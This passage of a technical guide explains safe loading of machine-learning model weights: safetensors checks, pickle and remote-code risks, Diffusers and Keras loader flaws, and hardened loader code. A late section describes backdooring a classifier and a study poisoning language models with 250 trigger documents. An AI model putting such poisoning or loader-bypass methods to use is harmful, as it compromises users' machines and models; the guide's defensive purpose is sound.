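                  "data_offsets": [0, 1800]},
 "conv1.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [6],
                  "data_offsets": [1800, 1824]},
 ...
```

F32 means each number takes four bytes. The 450 numbers of conv1.weight fill the first 1,800 bytes of the data, and the six numbers of conv1.bias fill the next 24.

To rebuild conv1.bias, the reader takes those 24 bytes and gives them the listed shape. The pickle in a PyTorch checkpoint has to import and call `_rebuild_tensor_v2` to do the same. A safetensors header has no instruction for importing or calling anything. If someone replaced "conv1.bias" with the name of a function that runs system commands, the user would just get a tensor with that name.

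As a result, the safetensors format is less flexible. The header can hold notes, such as the model's licence, but only as text, so a laboratory can't store its TrainingSettings object there. Tensors also can't share storage. In PyTorch's example, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and another holds the even numbers among them. A safetensors file would need a separate copy of the even numbers.

### What the reader checks

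A header can contain false entries, so Hugging Face's reader checks several things before it returns any tensors:

- The header is no longer than 100 MB, which limits the memory needed to read it.
- Each tensor starts where the previous one ended, with no gaps or overlaps.
- The space each tensor takes up matches its shape and number type.
- The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

The third check blocks the kind of false label that caused trouble for weights_only before PyTorch 2.10.0. If someone changes the shape of conv1.bias from 6 to 450, the reader calculates that the tensor needs 1,800 bytes, finds only 24, and rejects the file. Because tensors can't overlap, loading a file shouldn't take more memory than the file's size.

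The last check came out of a security audit. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems, none of high severity. Four of them show where a format for plain numbers can still go wrong:

- Extra data. The reader accepted files with other material after the last tensor. Someone could append a Keras model to a safetensors model, and different programs would load different models from the same file. The auditors made their own report a valid PDF and a valid zip archive to illustrate the problem. The reader now rejects extra data.
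- Overflow. The reader multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for results too large to store. On a 64-bit computer, 2³² × 2³² wraps round to zero, so a tensor with those dimensions would appear to need no data at all. A program that used such a tensor could crash. The reader now detects the overflow.
- Duplicate names. If a header lists the same tensor twice, Hugging Face's reader rejects it, but Python's own JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular one for the Go language keeps the first. Hugging Face updated the documentation to forbid duplicates, though it warns that other readers may not obey.
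- Conversion. Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch checkpoints called torch.load without weights_only, so converting a malicious checkpoint would run its code. The script now shows a warning and asks for confirmation.

To convert an old checkpoint to a format that holds only numbers, somebody has to load the pickle once, and that person takes the same risk as any other user of torch.load. The new format protects only people who receive the converted file.

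Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems. It left the other, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them in legitimate models. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI to move towards using the format by default.

Two consultants did the audit in a week, and it covers the code as it stood in March 2023. But a week is enough time for two people to check much of a library this small. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras used.

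### Old files beside the new ones

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, and "tens of thousands of models" use it, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The project joined the foundation in spring 2026, and its developers are working with PyTorch's developers to use the format in PyTorch itself.

Kellas and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were still available only as pickle files. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors files had 1.70 billion downloads a month, partly because publishers often keep the pickle after converting it. A program with the pickle's URL hard-coded will keep downloading it, even if a safetensors copy is in the same folder.

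load_url can't read safetensors at all, because it passes every download to torch.load. The file's name gives no protection either. If someone renames a malicious pickle to model.safetensors and a program fetches it with load_url, torch.load looks at the contents, recognises a pickle and runs it.

### Flaws in other readers

PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading a file in this format "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That claim is reasonable given the format, but it can fail if a program reads the file incorrectly.

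Hugging Face wrote its reader in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to read past the end of its data. The overflow that the auditors found could therefore cause a crash but not leak other memory. The unconfirmed bug report *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* concerns an independent reader written in C, which lacks this protection. One of the reader's functions checks where a tensor's data starts but not where it ends. The header of the report's 75-byte test file lists a tensor of a million numbers. A program that relied on the listed shape would read almost 4 MB of whatever came next in memory.

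GGUF also stores its tensors as plain numbers, but a GGUF file usually carries a chat template too, which the loading program runs. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions, and a secure program runs them in a sandbox that keeps them away from the rest of Python. llama-cpp-python, a package for using GGUF models from Python, lacked this sandbox until version 0.2.72, released in 2024, so a malicious template could run code on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359). A sandboxed template can still change the text that the model reads, as the templates in the malicious GGUF files in Malspark's scan did.

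### Where the model's code comes from

A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's architecture. For ResNet-50 this hardly matters, because the code comes with TorchVision, which the user already trusts. A research group with a new kind of model has to supply its own Python code, and anyone who wants to use the weights has to run that code.

torch.hub.load does this for repositories on GitHub. It downloads the repository, runs a file called hubconf.py, and then calls the function in it that builds the requested model. Before the download, it checks whether the user trusts the repository. The trust_repo argument controls this check, and in Debian's copy of the PyTorch 2.6.0 code it works as follows:

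| trust_repo | What happens with an unfamiliar repository |
|---|---|
| None (the default) | PyTorch prints a warning and runs the code |
| "check" | PyTorch asks the user for permission |
| False | PyTorch asks for permission, as it also does for familiar repositories |
| True | PyTorch adds the repository to a trusted list and runs the code |

The documentation says that the default would change to "check" in version 2.0, but the 2.6.0 code still has None.

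PyTorch trusts a repository if it belongs to one of four accounts connected with PyTorch and Facebook, if the user has approved it before, or if a copy is already in the download folder. The last rule spared existing users many prompts when PyTorch introduced the check. Because of it, users who keep the default setting also see the warning only once for each repository. The first call prints the warning but still downloads the repository, and PyTorch trusts that copy from then on, even if the user switches to "check".

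Approval also applies to the repository's name, not to a particular version of its code. If someone later hijacks the account, a user who downloads the code again gets the hijacker's version without being asked to approve it.

Hugging Face's libraries have a similar setting, trust_remote_code, which is off by default. If a model needs Python code from its repository, loading stops with an error until the user turns the setting on. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. All 26 models on PyTorch's hub include custom code. None of the five sites in the study runs such code in a full sandbox.

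The team also ran several code checkers on the repositories. One of them, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the repositories with custom code on Hugging Face and 38% of those on PyTorch's hub, most often for unsafe use of pickle. These are signs of careless programming, and the study doesn't present them as attacks. But a user who chooses safetensors for the weights may still unpickle data if the model's own code does it.

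Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners that Hugging Face relies on, including PickleScan and ModelScan, on the same repositories. None flagged anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mostly examine saved model files, so they aren't designed to check ordinary Python.

Many users don't understand what they are agreeing to. The team read 612 online discussions of the two trust settings, mostly on GitHub. Some people thought that trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's description, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

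### The Diffusers flaws

In *FaceHugger* (July 2026), Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran described how a malicious repository could run code on machines where trust_remote_code was off. The flaws were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, which has about seven million downloads a month. They trace all the flaws to one design mistake.

Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code. Then it went through the downloaded files, worked out which code the model needed, and ran it. The second stage had no check of its own, so any custom code that the first stage missed would run without permission. There were several ways for that to happen:

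- A missing name. Users can choose a custom pipeline, the code that makes a model's parts work together. If they didn't, the second stage turned Python's empty value, None, into text and looked for a file with that name. The check ignored such a file. This is the flaw in Debian's *CVE-2026-44827*.
- A change halfway through. Diffusers downloaded the model's settings, checked them, and fetched everything else in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code after the check. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) covers this flaw.
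- A second source. If the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, Diffusers checked only the first. If the model was in a folder on the user's own disk, Diffusers skipped the download stage, and the check with it. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) groups three flaws of this kind.

The gap between the two requests lasted only about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so an attacker couldn't count on catching a particular victim. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly change it and change it back, and some downloaders would get the malicious version. That flaw has a severity score of 7.5, while the others score 8.8.

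Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all of the bugs by moving the check to the step that loads the code, according to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026). Hugging Face released this version around the start of May, so people who update regularly had the fix almost three months before the full details came out.

Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. It affects people who have turned on trust_remote_code, perhaps after reading a repository's code. Some loading functions read the settings from one version of the repository and then fetched the code from the newest version, which could differ. Transformers prints a warning about the new code but runs it anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, and Zaban and Shani advise users to request a fixed revision of the model.

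A similar report had already appeared on 5 June, when Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, described a Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

An attacker could have exploited any of the Diffusers flaws with a repository whose weights were all in safetensors. The weights could have been harmless, because the malicious code was in a Python file next to them.

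### Loaders advertised as safe

Some formats try to store a whole model, including its architecture, without letting it run arbitrary code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compared how Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost save models. It also looked at five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads.

Some of the libraries' formats are safer because they can express very little. ONNX builds every model from a limited set of mathematical operations. XGBoost's models all have the same basic structure, so the file only needs to record each model's details. TensorFlow's SavedModel, by contrast, can store almost any calculation, and its developers warn people not to load one from a stranger.

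Keras and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, tried to combine flexibility with safety. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, as safetensors does for its tensors. But their JSON contains the names of Python classes and functions, which the loader then looks up and uses, so safety depends on how well the loader checks those names. The Italian team behind the comparison found six flaws in these checks, and each let a malicious file run code:

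| Loader | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as parts of a model | Version 3.9 permits only a short list of modules |
| Keras | A model could use Keras's own functions to turn safe_mode off | Keras restricted the types of object and blocked several functions |
| Keras | The loader ignored safe_mode for the older HDF5 format, without a warning | Version 3.11.3 applies it to both formats |
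| Skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which part of the object the file requested | Version 0.12.0 checks both |
| Skops | The loader checked one module name and then used another | Version 0.12.0 requires the names to agree |
| Skops | A tool for writing model descriptions switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a zip archive | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

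safe_mode is the Keras setting that is supposed to block unsafe code, and it is on by default. When the team reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's security staff replied that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. Many users won't have the fixes yet, since Keras releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

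The team also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the subject was security. Of the 62 who took part, 53 had loaded or shared models. These 53 rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 people |
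| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 people |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 people |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 people |

People are right to feel safer with either protection on. With it off, both scripts let a file run any code, but far fewer people noticed the danger in PyTorch's. The names probably explain much of this, since "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning and "weights_only=False" sounds like a choice about what to load. The team surveyed too few people to establish how common these views are, and recruited them through social media and personal contacts. Still, safe_mode got the highest rating of the four, which suggests that a reassuring name can lead people to trust code more than they should.

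### Harmful numbers in a valid file

Safetensors doesn't protect against the other danger, a model that someone has trained to misbehave. Hugging Face's reader checks how many numbers a tensor contains, but not their values.

A simplified version of the classifier with the yellow square shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence about a picture and approves it if the total is above zero. One input is 1 if the picture has a small yellow square in the corner and 0 otherwise, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight of 50 before adding it to the total. The classifier refuses a forbidden picture that scores −8 without the square, but with the square the same picture scores 42 and passes. In a model that nobody has tampered with, that weight might be 0.2. Both numbers take up four bytes, and the two files have identical headers.

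Such a rule is called a backdoor. In a real network, training usually spreads it over many weights, so no single number looks suspicious.

The publisher may not know about the backdoor either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents that contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 weren't reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

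Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could produce a subtler or more dangerous backdoor. But an attacker who can get a few hundred pages into a public collection of text doesn't need access to the publisher's computers or to the weights file.

A provenance record describes where a model came from and how its publisher made it. If the record names the original publisher and a signature supports it, users can reject a copy that a stranger has retrained to add a backdoor. But the record can't show that the original is clean. In the experiment with the 250 documents, a complete and accurate record would list the training text, and the text's hash would match, because the poisoned documents were in the collection from the start.

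Repeating the training from the same record would also reproduce the backdoor. The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the poisoned documents, because users can then look up which other models were trained on the same collection and stop using them.

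## How should a program load a remote model?

Suppose a clinic's program uses a hospital's skin classifier and reads the address of the weights from a settings file:

```python
state = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(settings["model_url"])
```

The publisher, the hijacker, the network attacker, the URL supplier and the folder attacker can all run code on the clinic's machine through this line. A few changes stop most of these attackers.

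### Fixing the address

The programmer first moves the address into the source code:

```python
URL = "https://north.example/skin/classifier-3.pth"
```

This stops the URL supplier, because nobody can change the address without changing the program. A program that has to accept addresses from users needs an allowlist instead. HTTPS stops the network attacker, unless the hospital's server redirects to a plain HTTP address, which load_url would follow. The publisher, the hijacker and the folder attacker can still attack.

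### Separating the download from the loading

PyTorch's download_url_to_file function saves a file without opening it, so the programmer can replace load_url with two calls:

```python
torch.hub.download_url_to_file(URL, path)
state = torch.load(path)
```

In PyTorch 2.6 or later, this turns on restricted unpickling, because torch.load's own default applies. That blocks the usual kind of malicious pickle. In older versions, the change doesn't block malicious pickles by itself, but it makes it possible to add a check between the two lines.

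### Checking the full hash on every load

The programmer gets the file's full SHA-256 hash from a source the clinic trusts and writes it into the program, since an attacker can match eight digits in seconds. The program then compares it with the file's hash before every load:

```python
data = path.read_bytes()
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != SHA256:
    raise ValueError("not the expected file")
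state = torch.load(io.BytesIO(data), weights_only=True)
```

The program reads the file into memory once, then checks and loads that copy. If it read the file twice, an attacker with write access to the folder could swap the file between reads. If the expected hash is missing or in capitals, the program rejects every file, whereas load_url would accept them all.

The hash check stops the folder attacker, the network attacker (even after a redirect), and a hijacker who replaces the file after the programmer recorded its hash. It doesn't stop a dishonest publisher or a hijacker who replaced the file before then.

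This approach uses more memory because the program briefly holds both the file and the finished tensors. ResNet-50 needs about 98 MB extra, but a large language model might not fit. For a file that size, the program can hash the file in pieces and then load it from disk, as long as no other user can write to the folder.

### Choosing the format

If the hospital also publishes its weights as safetensors, the last line becomes:

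```python
state = safetensors.torch.load(data)
```

The publisher then can't run code through the weights file unless the software that reads it has a flaw. The publisher can still train the classifier to misbehave, and no loader can prevent that. For files too large to hold in memory twice, Hugging Face's *Torch API* documents a load_file function that reads from disk.

If the hospital offers only a pickle, the program should keep weights_only=True and run on PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, the first version without the memory flaw described in OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). This blocks ordinary attacks by the publisher but leaves more room for unusual ones than safetensors does. PyTorch's *Security Policy* also ranks safetensors as safer, saying that it "gives the most safety" but supports the least, while weights_only=True is "secure to our knowledge" but has a much larger attack surface.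 Those quotes are from the version 2.6.0 policy, which predates the disclosure of both serious flaws in the weights_only restriction. PyTorch changed the policy in October 2025 to document the restriction's limits.

With weights_only=True, PyTorch won't load some old files whatever they contain, including all files in its early tar format. The example in load_url's documentation uses a file in that format, so it should fail with this setting. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 would also fail to load with weights_only=True.

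Programmers can also keep load_url and use it with safetensors files. PyTorch announced that torch.load can open these files as of version 2.13. In recent source code, torch.load passes any path ending in .safetensors to the safetensors reader, which rejects a renamed pickle. But load_url first unpacks single-entry zip archives, and the name of the file inside need not end in .safetensors. Callers should therefore set weights_only=True even when the URL ends in .safetensors.

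### Using a private folder

With a folder of its own, the clinic's finished loader looks like this:

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

import safetensors.torch
import torch

URL = "https://north.example/skin/classifier-3.safetensors"
SHA256 = "..."  # all 64 digits, in lower case
FOLDER = Path.home() / ".clinic-models"

def load_weights():
    FOLDER.mkdir(mode=0o700, exist_ok=True)
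    path = FOLDER / f"{SHA256}.safetensors"
    if not path.exists():
        torch.hub.download_url_to_file(URL, str(path), SHA256)
    data = path.read_bytes()
    if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != SHA256:
        raise ValueError(f"{path} is not the expected file")
    return safetensors.torch.load(data)
```

On Linux and macOS, mode 0o700 lets only the owner open the folder. The mode has no effect on a folder that already exists, so the programmer should check that folder's permissions. The hash check already stops an attacker who tampers with the folder from running code, but the attacker could still make the program fail by replacing or deleting the file. Making the folder private prevents this too.

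The cached file's name contains the hash, so when the programmer enters the hash of a new release, the program downloads the new file instead of loading the old one from the cache. Passing the hash to download_url_to_file makes PyTorch immediately delete a download that doesn't match it, but a hijacker can still fill the disk by sending a file that never ends.

### Finding unsafe calls in other people's code

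The clinic's program probably also uses libraries that load models on their own. TorchFix, a code checker for PyTorch programs, can find some of these loading calls. PyTorch Labs' *TorchFix* describes it as beta software that runs alone or inside Flake8, a common Python code checker. When run alone, it can also fix some of the problems it finds.

PyPI's *TorchFix* describes a rule, TOR102, that flags torch.load calls with no weights_only argument. The description doesn't cover calls that set weights_only=False, and it doesn't mention load_url. The security checker Bandit has a similar rule, *B614*, which lists only torch.load and torch.serialization.load. A program could therefore call load_url without weights_only and pass both tools without a warning.

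A plain text search fills most of the gap:

```
grep -rnE "load_url|load_state_dict_from_url|weights_only *= *False" \
  --include="*.py" .
```

The programmer should run the search in the project's folder and again in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. The second search would find, for example, the unsafe call in Flair that HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) lists. Someone still has to read each result and work out where the file being loaded comes from.

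### Forcing the restriction on

Editing an installed library is a poor solution, because the next update will undo the change. PyTorch offers an environment variable for this case:

```
export TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1
```

PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* (2025) states that the variable applies "even if weights_only=False was passed at the callsite", and recent source code behaves this way. It therefore affects load_url, which always passes the argument explicitly, and the calls inside TorchVision, timm and Flair. The variable dates from PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, the change that first gave torch.load the option.

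PyTorch accepts 1, y, yes and true as values. It ignores anything else without a warning, including "on". A harmless test shows whether the setting works:

```python
import datetime, torch
torch.save(datetime.date(2026, 12, 5), "date.pth")
torch.load("date.pth", weights_only=False)
```

If the variable is active, the last line fails with an error that names datetime.date. If it isn't, the line returns the date.

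A variable with a similar name, TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, turns the restriction off in any call that omits the weights_only argument. Someone may have set it after upgrading to version 2.6 to keep one old library working, but it would also remove the new default's protection from every other library in the same program. If both variables are on, torch.load raises an error.

Programs that need files the restriction blocks, such as those that use Flair's existing models, break when it is forced on. So does any library that passes its own pickle module to torch.load. The restriction affects only torch.load, so a library that calls Python's pickle directly is as dangerous as before.

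### Converting an old pickle

Sometimes the only copy of a model is an old checkpoint that the restriction blocks. The clinic, for instance, may have a 2018 classifier that a former employee saved as a whole model object. The programmer should first check which names the file needs and whether allowing a few harmless ones is enough to load it. If so, the programmer can convert the file to safetensors with the restriction on.

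If it isn't, somebody has to open the file without restriction. PyTorch recommends weights_only=False for old checkpoints that contain whole models, but its security policy says that this "MUST never be done" with an untrusted file. The clinic can follow both pieces of advice only if it has some reason to trust the checkpoint. If the pickle comes from a stranger, it's better to find another model.

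Even with a fairly trustworthy file, the clinic should do the conversion once, in an isolated process that has no network and no passwords. With Docker, a common tool for running containers, the command could be:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --memory 4g --user 1000:1000 \
  -v "$PWD/old:/old:ro" -v "$PWD/new:/new" \
  converter python /convert.py
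```

The clinic prepares the converter image beforehand with PyTorch, safetensors and the model's own code. The process can read the folder called old, but apart from temporary files it can write only to the one called new. The script needs three main lines:

```python
model = torch.load("/old/model.pth", map_location="cpu", weights_only=False)
tensors = {k: t.contiguous().clone() for k, t in model.state_dict().items()}
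save_file(tensors, "/new/model.safetensors")
```

The call to clone gives every tensor its own storage, because tensors in a safetensors file can't share storage. It also keeps unused data out of the file. In an example from PyTorch, saving five numbers sliced from a tensor of 999 writes all 999 to the file, but cloning the slice first saves only the five.

The clinic then deletes the container, records the converted file's hash and gives everyone that file. It should also remove the old pickle from shared folders, or a forgotten script may keep loading it.

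### What isolation doesn't protect

Malicious code in the pickle runs before the script saves anything, and it can control everything the process writes. It could change the weights or save another pickle as model.safetensors. The clinic should therefore take only the file it expects, open it with the safetensors reader, and compute the hash outside the container.

For a checkpoint in the zip format, the clinic can also check the converted weights, because any zip program can extract the original storages without running the pickle. A script outside the container can confirm that the bytes of each converted tensor appear in one of those storages. This would catch altered weights, but it would miss two tensors of the same size whose names had been swapped, and it can't show that the original weights were good.

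A container shares the core of the host's operating system, so it isn't a perfect barrier either. PyTorch suggests containers and virtual machines as sandboxes in its security policy, but warns on its TorchServe page that loading an untrusted model archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation". A virtual machine runs its own operating system and gives better protection, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

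Credentials inside the isolated process are particularly dangerous. In 2024, HiddenLayer found that a malicious model could take over the service that converts models to safetensors on Hugging Face, according to The Hacker News. An attacker could have tampered with other models that people sent for conversion. A conversion process should handle one file and have no access to keys, and a separate program should publish the result.

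### A student running a published model

PyTorch's policy says that a model's trustworthiness "is not binary" and that users should match their caution to the model and its use. A student who wants to classify some photographs with ResNet-50 doesn't need a virtual machine. A reasonable minimum is to:

- use a named set of weights from TorchVision, or a safetensors file from the original publisher's account,
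- install PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, not the older package in Debian's stable release,
- set TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1, and
- keep the cache in the student's own home folder, even if the university offers a shared disk.

This takes a few minutes. The main drawback is that old research checkpoints will sometimes fail to load. If the blocked name seems out of place, the student should ask the publisher for a plain state dict.

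If the model comes with its own Python code, these steps don't restrict that code. Recent versions of torch.hub.load ask for permission before running code from an unfamiliar repository, whereas version 2.6.0 only printed a warning. The student should say yes only after checking who wrote the code, and preferably run it on a machine without important files or keys.

### A company with an internal mirror

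A company with dozens of programs can have one small team download each model, check its hash or signature, convert it to safetensors if necessary, and put it on an internal server called a mirror. The company's programs load models only from the mirror, and a firewall stops them from reaching public hubs.

Each program should still contain the full hash of its model. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the mirror can attack every program at once. Servers should also run with the environment variable on, in case a library makes its own call to load_url. PyTorch's policy recommends distributing weights and Python code separately. This suits the arrangement because the company can review model code along with the rest of its software.

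The mirror needs regular work. When a publisher releases better weights, the team has to check and convert them, and every program that will use them needs a new hash. Researchers will complain about the delay, and some will try to bypass the mirror if a new model takes weeks to appear.

Upgrading PyTorch can be harder. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't upgrade to version 2.6.0 tried to fix the 2025 flaw by copying ten changes from that version into 2.1.2, but the tests failed. Someone replied that such an old version probably wasn't worth repairing, and that the flaw only mattered to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general". A company in this position can convert its models to safetensors on a newer machine and have the old program read those files instead of using torch.load.

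PyTorch (2026) promised in its version 2.14 announcement that TorchVision 0.29 would work with later versions of PyTorch. Upgrades should therefore become easier, since companies no longer have to upgrade the two packages together.

### A service that accepts users' models

The website that evaluates strangers' classifiers has no trusted hash to check files against and no publisher to rely on, so it should accept only safetensors files for architectures whose code it already has. It should also ask visitors to upload their files instead of supplying a URL. The server then has no visitor-supplied URL to fetch, which removes the risk of server-side request forgery, though visitors with slow connections will dislike uploading.

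If the website has to accept addresses, it can divide the work between two processes. One has network access, follows the URL rules and saves the file without opening it. The other opens the file and runs the model in a virtual machine with no network, no credentials, and limits on memory and time. The website should use a new virtual machine for each model and delete it afterwards, so that one customer's file can't affect another's.

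PyTorch's policy also advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. The website should therefore test skin classifiers on photographs that would do little harm if leaked, not on patients' private pictures.

These rules exclude some customers. People with old pickle files have to convert them on their own machines, and the website has to add support for each new architecture by hand. If the website lets customers send their own model code instead, it runs strangers' programs, so its security depends almost entirely on the virtual machine and very little on the format of the weights.
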